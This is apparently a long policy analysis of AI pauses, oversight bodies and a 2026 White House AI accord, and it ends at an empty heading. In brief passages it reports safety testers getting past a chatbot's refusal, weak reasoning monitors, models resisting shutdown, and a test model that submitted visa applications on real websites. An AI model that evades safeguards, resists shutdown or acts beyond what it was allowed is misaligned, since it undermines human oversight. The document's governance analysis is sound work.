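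A government could help by coordinating the companies. They may break competition law if they privately agree to delay their products, and none can inspect its rivals. Officials could grant a legal exemption, collect each company's plans in confidence and announce when all of them had met the condition. The companies would then have far less reason to wait for one another.

### What the US Constitution allows

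An American company affected by a pause would probably sue, and it might first argue that the pause violates its freedom of speech. The First Amendment protects some software because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program, and a federal court in California agreed that the code was speech. The appeals court later distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only machines execute. The case never became binding precedent, so the question is still open.

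Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. This seems sensible, since researchers can explain ideas by writing out algorithms, but people don't read a model's trillion numbers to learn what its developer thinks. The amendment probably also protects text that people produce with a model's help, though the model itself would have no right to speak.

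A licence to publish also raises the problem of prior restraint, which means forbidding speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, but they tolerate some licensing schemes with proper safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed time and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove their case. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept model licensing as an administrative restraint of this kind, even if they find that it involves speech.

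That answer fits licensing better than a pause. During a pause, the authority refuses every application, perhaps for years, so it can't meet a requirement to decide each one promptly. If a court held that releasing a model was speech, an open-ended pause would be very hard to defend, though an ordinary licence might survive. The government would have two good replies. Training a model in private communicates nothing, and courts are more lenient towards rules that ignore the content of speech, as a compute threshold does. A pause on training therefore looks legally safer than a pause on publishing weights, and either would be easier to defend with an end date.

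Restrictions on research are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Mark and Scher think that secrecy rules for AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint, which is lawful only if the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They cite as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government keep nuclear research secret. But physicists could explain how a bomb would work, while AI researchers disagree about whether and when AI will become uncontrollable. MIRI's agreement, which Scher also helped to write, would ban some research on algorithms, and the American government might find that part the hardest to put into law.

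Congress would have to clearly authorise any licensing system, because courts don't let agencies settle questions of great economic and political importance under vague old statutes. Even with that authority, the agency's ordinary rulemaking procedures may be too slow to keep up with AI.

Mark and Scher see little danger to model licensing on fair-procedure grounds. They advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Under a pause, a company that already holds a licence would have a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only applied. LawAI criticised the federal government for acting against an AI company in 2026 without due process, and wants legislation to remedy this as soon as possible. If a pause were written into a statute, companies could at least know in advance whom it covers and how to appeal.

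### A training run that is half finished

Suppose a company plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, on about 29,000 H100s. If a pause begins on day 50, the company will have used about $70 million of computing and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that point.

If the government has only stopped granting new licences, a company that already has one can finish its training run. Once a pause looks likely, AI developers will therefore rush to get licences and start their next runs early, perhaps before their safety staff are ready, much as property developers pour foundations ahead of a change in planning law. Legislators can discourage this by exempting only runs that had begun by an earlier date, such as the day they introduced the bill.

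The Sanders and Casar bill would probably stop the run, which passed 10²⁵ FLOP on day 10. The pause would begin at once, and the sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for work in progress. On day 9, the company could still have halted just below the threshold and kept a model that the pause didn't cover.

Under MIRI's agreement, the company would reach the ceiling at the end of the first day and have to stop the run. A halt to construction would not affect it, since the chips are already in place. If the companies had agreed to slow down, this run would probably finish and the next one would be delayed, depending on the terms.

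If a pause stops a training run halfway, the company still has the checkpoint. Since capability usually rises slowly with compute, that checkpoint may be nearly as strong as the finished model would have been. The company could use relatively little compute to turn it into a working agent and use it for internal research. A pause that does not cover checkpoints would therefore fail to restrict the model that prompted it.

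Deleting the checkpoint would be wasteful and impossible to verify. A better rule would let the company keep it in secure storage, under inspection, and forbid anyone to train or run it except for approved safety tests. When the pause ended, the company could resume from day 50, having lost time but not the $70 million. Idle chips would cost about another $1.4 million a day, though the company could rent them out to run existing models.

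### A jump after the pause

Critics of pauses often warn of a hardware overhang. During a pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all the new chips and algorithms at once, and capability may jump.

Suppose training stops for two years while the stock of AI chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. By the end, developers have four times the computing power and nine times the efficiency, which together are equivalent to 36 times as much compute. Without the pause, they would have made the same gain in several steps, and safety researchers could have studied each new generation of models before the next arrived.

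The objection that AI capabilities would jump when a pause ends is a good one if the pause ends suddenly, but it probably overstates the jump. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models with them, although they would still want some for running existing models. Algorithms would also improve more slowly without large experiments.

The type of pause matters too. A halt to data-centre construction limits the number of chips, which in the example would reduce the jump from 36-fold to about ninefold. Scher and colleagues would restrict both chips and research on algorithms. They still expect models trained at the ceiling they propose to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

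A government can also lift a pause gradually. If it let developers triple their effective compute every six months, they would take about two years to use up a 36-fold gain. Companies with large stockpiles of chips would press officials hard to go faster, so the schedule should be part of the original law.

### Movement abroad, enforcement and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without wider enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Chinese developers might need longer than six months, because they learn partly by copying American models and would have no new ones to copy. But setting up a federal department and writing its rules would almost certainly take more than six months, so the standstill in the Sanders and Casar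 bill could easily outlast the American lead.

Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, a task Sanders compared to President Reagan's nuclear talks with the Soviet Union, but the domestic pause would not be delayed until those talks succeeded.

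Companies might also move their own work overseas. The data-centre bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country both requires government approval of AI products and guarantees that workers share in the gains, so the bill would come close to banning American exports of AI chips worldwide. This would hurt allies as well as rivals and give foreign chipmakers a strong incentive to supply those markets instead.

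Enforcing a pause at home would be easier, at least for the largest training runs, which are hard to hide. Small improvements are harder to police. A developer could train an existing model a little further each month, keeping each round far below the threshold, and end up with a much stronger model. Inspectors could catch this only if they added the rounds together.

Very severe penalties may make enforcement less credible. A judge would hesitate to dissolve a company whose models run in thousands of hospitals and offices, and its managers would know that. A fine that grows each day would be a more believable threat. The risk of prison might work better on individual employees, who could report an illegal training run or refuse to take part in it.

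A pause also delays any benefits of the next models. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake." ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families.

These losses would be real, but they could be much larger under the bill's permanent ban than under its one-year pause. The pause would delay a new drug by at most about a year, and researchers could meanwhile use existing models and specialised ones trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. The ban could prevent some treatments from ever arriving. The bill's sponsors can reply that curing diseases doesn't require superintelligence, which is plausible if the word means a system far beyond any human expert. The objection to the ban is much stronger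 if it also covers models only somewhat better than people at most tasks, because medical researchers may want those systems most.

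## Choosing an oversight body: task force, institute, board or agency

A government should decide what a new oversight body must be able to do before it chooses a name. A voluntary review needs little more than good testers, while a licensing pause needs an authority that can refuse licences and enforce the refusal. A body's name is also an unreliable guide to its powers. The EU's AI Office does the work of an agency, and the AI Safety Board in Senator Warner's bill would be a regulator.

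### Six powers

If companies cooperate, an oversight body can gather information, test models and advise the government without a statute, but it needs one to make binding rules, issue licences or punish offenders.

Task forces and institutes seldom have such a law, while agencies usually do. Boards vary more. Some only advise, while others decide cases or write rules.

Another option is a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs itself, usually supervised by a public regulator. American stockbrokers have one called FINRA. Firms that deal with the public must generally join, and FINRA inspects them and can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve its rules. The AI industry has no comparable body. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023, shares research and safety practices but can't punish a member.

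All the bodies in the table can advise. The entries for the last three American bodies describe proposals.

| Body | Information | Testing | Binding rules | Licences | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Members must supply it | Inspects firms | Yes, if the SEC approves | Registers brokers | Fines, expulsion |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | By agreement | Through other bodies | No | No | No |
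| AISI (UK) | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | By agreement | By agreement | No, only voluntary standards | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Can demand it | Can insist on it | Mostly guidance and codes | No, but can withdraw a model | Fines |
| New York's oversight office | Can demand it | No | Yes | No | Attorney General can sue |
| AI Safety Board (Warner) | Could demand it | Could insist on it | Yes | No | Daily fines |
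| Frontier AI Systems Administration (Gladstone) | Could demand it | Could insist on it | Yes | Yes | Civil and criminal liability |
| Department of AI (Sanders and Casar) | Could demand it | Could insist on it | Yes | Yes | Prison, dissolution |

### The British and American institutes

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two main reasons for creating the body now called AISI. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and some national-security tests require such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them. For example, to judge whether a chatbot's advice on a weapon is dangerous, a tester must know which steps an amateur would get wrong.

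AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm.

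CAISI, its American counterpart, is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It too relies on voluntary agreements, such as those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

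Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a company to do anything, yet they have had very different success. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Companies write those documents and choose whom to credit, so the count is only a rough measure. Still, it suggests that an institute can improve a model's safeguards by finding faults that the developer missed.

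Funding explains part of the difference. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both ratios are reasonable, depending on whether CAISI's budget includes a separate loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, and the loan brought the total to about $15 million.

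CAISI has also had far less political support. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's June order took the model offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. The dispute was mainly between people who had influence with the president.

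In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. NIST has still posted notices about Chinese models since then, as well as draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps an attacker, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The missing reports seem to be those on American models, the ones most Americans use.

Even for a well-supported institute, persuasion eventually stops being enough. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, compares AISI to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers. Companies currently have good reason to cooperate with AISI because it gives them free expert testing. That may change as models become more dangerous. Once AISI has told a company about a serious risk, the company can no longer claim ignorance if it is sued for negligence, so its lawyers may advise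 against asking AISI to test its models.

Ritchie wants Britain to add a regulator. The main objection is that companies would stop confiding in AISI if the regulator could use what they said against them. Ritchie would address this by keeping the two bodies separate and strictly limiting what they share, just as AISI already withholds confidential information from Britain's competition and communications regulators.

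American aviation has a similar division. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine an airline, and the law keeps its reports out of damages suits. The arrangement would need an exception for AI, however, because AISI's scientists should be able to tell the regulator if they find that a model on sale could help someone start a pandemic.

### The EU AI Office and New York's office

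The European Commission's AI Office combines scientists and enforcers in one body. The Commission set it up in 2024 and planned for more than 140 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers and economists. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. Its enforcement powers come from the AI Act, and a company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine.

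The EU AI Office can enforce the AI Act against a company in California because it wants to sell in Europe. But the Office has to cover much more of the act than frontier models, and also runs programmes to help European businesses adopt AI. Its legal powers far exceed AISI's, though AISI may well have more people who can test a frontier model in depth. The Office is also a department of the Commission, whose political leaders could have trade reasons to be lenient or harsh with an American company.

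New York's legislators chose a cheaper option by placing their office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Under the RAISE Act, the office can write rules, collect information from large frontier developers, charge them fees to cover its costs and publish a yearly report. The state's Attorney General, who is elected separately, brings the lawsuits. The act is not yet in force, so the office has no record to judge.

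The department's history is encouraging, because its 2017 cybersecurity rules for banks influenced practice well beyond the state. But supervising a bank's computer security is very different from judging whether a model might deceive its developer. The office has no testing laboratory, so it will depend on what companies tell it unless it can get test results from AISI or CAISI.

### Senator Warner's AI Safety Board

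Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz introduced the AI Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 on 24 September. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with authority to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), frontier developers' main duties would be to adopt safety plans, give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger.

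The bill goes well beyond Warner's earlier Secure AI Act. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that the earlier bill would give the National Security Agency access 21 days before release, but would not require government approval or make a company fix anything. The newer bill would more than double that period and give access instead to a civilian board that could enforce its standards.

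The penalties look mild for the largest companies. The maximum of $250,000 per violation per day is about $91 million a year for a single continuing violation, and one-eightieth of the maximum daily fine in the House kill switch bill. A company that earned $20 million a day from a model would earn $250,000 in about 18 minutes. Several violations at once would raise the total, and a company might care more about the publicity than the fine.

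On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, saying the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to address the growing patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily. His objection stopped the bill that day without a count of how many senators supported it.

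The deal Cruz himself was negotiating would also have given the department considerable power. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were discussing a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The main disagreement is over who decides what developers must do. Warner's board would write standards in advance, whereas under a duty of care Congress would state a general obligation, and officials and judges would decide case by case whether a company had met it.

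A general duty is harder to evade and doesn't go out of date. But a developer can't be sure what it requires until somebody brings a case, and few judges could say how many times a tester should try to break a safeguard. A board can answer such questions and revise its answers. Courts can normally review an American agency's rules, so faster judicial review would address Cruz's concern about unchecked power better than removing the board's power to write standards.

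### Licensing agencies and a cabinet department

A licensing agency has more control than Warner's board, because a company can't begin frontier development until the agency agrees. The Frontier AI Systems Administration in the Gladstone plan would write rules and license frontier development, backed by civil and criminal liability. It would take over staff and standards from the interim stage, so it would already have both when applications arrived.

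Sanders and Casar propose a more ambitious body, a department that would monitor frontier systems from development onward and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown or making unauthorised cyberattacks. A board of AI experts would provide independent scientific advice.

Developers can't yet reliably remove an ability from a model, so supervising its removal is an odd task to give officials. The department would instead need to accept strong evidence that the model is restrained from using the ability, or it would have to forbid nearly every capable model.

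With cabinet rank, the head of the department could argue with the commerce and treasury secretaries as an equal, whereas CAISI's director was a minor figure in the June dispute. But a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time for any reason. Commission members who serve fixed terms are usually better protected, although the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to remove agency heads since 2020.

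### Promoting and policing: the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the standard example of the risk in asking one body to both promote and regulate a technology. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme. In 1954, Congress told the AEC both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from its reactors.

The conflict soon became visible. In 1956, a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers wrote that they had too little information to be confident the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The commission granted a construction permit anyway and at first refused to release the advice. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the advisers' reports to be public. In 1966, a loose piece of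 metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody outside was harmed.

By the early 1970s, public hearings had revealed that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own experts doubted the emergency cooling systems in ordinary reactors. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and moved research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

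Separating nuclear regulation from promotion did not solve every problem. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened, a presidential inquiry found traces of the old promotional attitude in the new regulator. Critics have since made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no responsibility for the benefits of nuclear power makes new reactors needlessly slow and expensive to build. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to reflect those benefits.

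CAISI's remit has a mild version of the AEC's problem. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons among CAISI's tasks. The list also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. An office that objects to European rules as excessive may hesitate to publish evidence that an American model needs them.

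The conflict does limited harm while CAISI only tests and advises, because CAISI grants no permits. It would matter much more if Congress gave CAISI or Warner's board real authority inside a department whose main purpose is economic growth. The Fermi case suggests that a law making the scientists' advice public would be a partial remedy, and it wouldn't require a new agency. Under such a law, the AEC could still have overruled its advisers, but people in Detroit would have known that it had done so.

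### A new body or an existing one

American legislators have considered several departments as the home for an AI oversight body. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill from the previous Congress, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation programme would be in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Transformer reports that some members of the House have considered moving CAISI to Energy, State or the Department of War.

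Energy is the strongest candidate of those three. It runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with security clearances who already study nuclear and biological dangers. An evaluation programme could start there within months, a large advantage for an interim measure. But the department has less experience of regulating software companies, and its laboratories use those companies' models in their research, so it would be overseeing its own suppliers.

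A new agency can choose its own mission and staff, but it spends its early years finding offices, hiring and writing procedures. Expanding an existing body and giving it a statute makes more sense for an interim stage. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would do this modestly. It would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. A statute would make it harder for the next administration to sideline CAISI and might help it recruit.

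A government can also license private auditors to do much of the inspection. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took this approach in their draft of the Great American AI Act. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, authorise $100 million in funding for it, and have it license and oversee the auditors. Transformer notes that each frontier company would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

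Auditors paid by the companies they inspect have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a later bill from Obernolte, is meant to address this. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that it would have the Government Accountability Office check every year whether the auditors were still independent of the developers. It would also create a public register of the largest developers. Companies worry that audits will be too strict. ArcaMax quoted NetChoice, a technology industry group, as warning that "aggressive" audits and data-sharing rules in legislation to write CAISI into law could expose trade secrets.

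### Staff, pay and independence

IFP estimates that CAISI would need about $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the running cost of an enlarged centre at $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set it up with secure computing facilities. These sums are small by federal standards. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its budget on this work as Britain does.

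Pay is a harder problem than the total budget. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, which brings the cost per person to about $350,000 with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would employ 43 people, with nothing left for computing. A leading AI company can offer a senior researcher several times the government salary, including shares.

IFP suggests using special pay scales for senior scientists, borrowing staff from other agencies and creating a foundation that could accept private money for fellowships. Money from industry would need strict limits, since a testing body shouldn't depend on the companies it tests. AISI has shown that governments can attract good people for less than industry pays, probably because the work gives them early access to many companies' models and a chance to influence policy.

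Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier company and may want to work for one again. A government can make them sell their shares, keep them away from decisions about former employers and impose a waiting period before they return to the industry. Excluding them altogether would leave very few candidates. Transformer links Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, and CAISI has lacked a permanent director for much of the time since.

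Independence from politicians involves a trade-off. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there. An unnamed White House official justified the move by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News fear the White House could alter or mute findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money.

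Britain's experience partly supports the second view, because Leung's post as the prime minister's adviser has probably increased AISI's influence. But AISI still publishes its work, so outsiders can compare what its scientists found with what ministers did. CAISI, by contrast, moved closer to the president after it stopped publishing much of its work. Legislators could allow this close relationship and still require CAISI to publish a summary of every completed evaluation by a fixed deadline, with a narrow exception for dangerous details.

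### Secrecy and the legislature

A body that handles weapons tests and trade secrets can't work entirely in public, which makes it harder for a legislature to notice when it fails. Senator Warner's office (2026) complained that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had spent eighteen days negotiating an end to the June order "outside of public view". During that time, the department allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 to chosen partners. By August, members of Congress were also asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

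The usual solution is to give the full evidence to a few legislators in private. The AEC's history shows the weakness of relying on this alone. Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy whose members could see nuclear secrets, but the committee became one of the industry's strongest supporters, and other legislators lacked the information to challenge it. It would be better to send classified reports to more than one committee, give an inspector general the right to see everything, and publish basic figures that would not help an attacker, such as the number of models tested and the number of objections raised.

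### National and state authority

A national body can use classified intelligence, negotiate with other countries and apply one set of rules to a model that people use everywhere. But states have been quicker to legislate. A company that has to comply with both California's and New York's laws faces modest extra work, since the two laws are similar.

The dispute is mainly about what the states should give up in return for a federal law. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Cruz wants federal standards to replace the differing state laws, while ARI and its allies want a federal minimum that states can exceed.

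Companies have a good case for a single rulebook on technical matters, such as the format of an incident report or the method of counting compute, but a weaker one for removing state enforcement before a federal body is working. If Congress overrode state laws on the day it created a regulator, and the regulator took two years to hire staff and write rules, nobody would enforce anything in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty lapse only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect. States could also keep the right to sue under the federal rules, in case an administration chose not to enforce them.

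### Relying on self-regulation and existing law

Many opponents of a new body think the government already has enough of them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that lies about its safety practices, the Commerce Department can restrict exports, and courts can award damages. Company engineers know their models far better than officials do and can change a safeguard in an afternoon, while a regulator's early mistakes might bind an entire industry.

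The administration broadly shares this view. On 29 September, President Trump and technology executives signed a statement that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. They acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". When a reporter asked why the companies deserved to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Senator Thom Tillis suggested in more detail that the industry devise its own rules and some form of certification, perhaps like the international standards for quality management.

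Schatz replied on the Senate floor that companies approaching some of the largest share offerings in history would be tempted to protect the value of those offerings before anything else. Even well-intentioned companies face that pressure, because a careful company can lose customers and investors to a careless one. Verification is also a problem. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

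Self-regulation can work under the right conditions. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The operators cooperated because another accident at any plant could have closed them all, and because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was ready to act if they failed. AI companies share some of that interest, since a disaster caused by one would bring restrictions on the rest. But most nuclear operators then served separate regions and had little to lose by helping one another, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and staff.

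Car safety regulation offers a compromise. American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, without waiting for approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then tests a sample of cars on sale and can order a recall. An AI regulator could let companies certify most models themselves and use its few experts to check some of them without warning. It could also penalize false statements. For models that might help someone make a biological weapon, or whose weights the developer intends to publish, the regulator would have to check before release, because a recall would come too late.

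## The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

In autumn 2026, the United States set up a task force on frontier AI without passing a law to support it. The leading companies' obligations come from a voluntary accord, so the task force has to rely on what they promised. The arrangement shows how much a temporary body can do without new powers.

### What the companies promised

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI of every kind. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety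 Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
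2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, because the people who run a control are often badly placed to notice that it has failed. The extra layers might have helped before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not applied it to the hacking tests. An internal team responsible for checking the monitoring might have found that gap, and if it had not, an outside auditor might have.

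The board committee is meant for a different failure, in which executives dismiss safety warnings from their own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had done this months before the attack, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If that is right, OpenAI was closer to recklessness than its own account suggests. With such a committee, staff could have bypassed those executives and reported to independent directors.

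Directors can be more independent at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace directors who object to a plan.

### Who is covered

The accord covers models during training, so, unlike the review under the June executive order, it applies to models a company never releases, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

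Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, as a headline by Stan pointed out, though both train their own models and rent computing power to other developers. No foreign company signed either, which leaves out Mistral in France and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.

The accord sets no compute or revenue threshold above which a company should join. This gap matters less today than it might in a year, because the six signatories include the makers of the strongest American models. But a new developer that reached the frontier in 2027 would have made no promise, and officials would have to persuade it to sign.

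Open weights are another gap. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, but it also publishes the weights of its own models. It can monitor these models during training, but not how other people use their copies.

### The task force

At the signing, Trump promised a board to oversee AI and an official to lead the work. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that he then announced the force on Sunday 4 October. It was meant to coordinate the federal government's efforts and keep the United States ahead. Trump did not explain what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

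Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Scott Kupor, who came to government from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump appointed to chair the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025. Clayton's position gives the Force access to intelligence on foreign developers and hackers, but much less authority over American companies, because the intelligence agencies do not regulate domestic business.

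The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. In that time, it has to answer what *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) calls "extremely thorny questions" about how the government should handle AI.

One working group, under Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, deals with the accord. The members also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover three subjects:

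- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes
- the control of models and accountability for what they do

The report could give later legislators a common account of the dangers, which is one of the main things an interim stage should produce, but its independence is open to question. The members Trump appointed to the council in March 2026 included Zuckerberg and Huang, who have since signed the accord. They know the technology well but have a large financial interest in what the report recommends. The council could reduce this conflict of interest by leaving the drafting to members and outside scientists who have no stake in a frontier developer.

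### What the government will learn

Stan reported that Michael is responsible for building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. This may be the most useful part of the Force's work, because the system could cover incidents that hurt nobody, which California's law mostly leaves out, and officials could warn other companies before the same fault appeared in their tests.

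The Force's first case shows the need for such a system. An Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, one of the unintended actions on real websites that the company disclosed in October.

The Force's leaders warned companies about late notification, but a company that reports late breaks no federal law or rule. Reporting promptly may also give a company's critics evidence to use against it. Officials could encourage reporting by promising confidentiality and sending useful warnings back to the companies that contribute, but they would still hear only about incidents that companies noticed and chose to share.

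The government may learn even less from the audits. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The text presents the four layers as a way to give customers and the public confidence, but it includes no promise to publish the auditors' findings or send them to the Force. A short public summary of what the auditors examined and which serious faults remained would give the public much more confidence than knowing only that a company had hired auditors.

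### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the Force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the following deadlines, which Stan listed from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public its plan and timetable for technical controls |
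| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet and check compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that says the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That assessment is fair, because anyone can now tell when a company misses a deadline. The last promise is weaker than the others, because a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting can keep that promise without holding one.

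The accord sets deadlines but doesn't specify who counts as an auditor. It allows an "auditor or evaluator", which could mean an accounting firm, a computer security company or a research group such as METR. An accounting firm can check whether staff follow a written procedure, while a group like METR can try to defeat the safeguard. A company could satisfy the accord with either, and would probably be more comfortable with the accounting firm. The word "independent" also needs a definition, since the companies will be paying their auditors.

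The scope of the audits is just as uncertain. Auditors are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer runs 700 agents and designs its monitoring software to read the logs of 1% of them, the software is operating as intended when it reads the logs of only seven agents. An auditor could approve it without asking whether 1% was enough.

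The minimum standards might answer that question, but each company will have its own, and they are due a month after the auditors are, so an auditor hired on 31 December may begin with no standard to audit against. There is also no deadline for finishing the audit, as Stan pointed out. The Force could fix much of this without a statute by asking all six companies to accept the same short list of controls, the same test of independence and a first report by, say, the end of June.

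### The case for self-regulation

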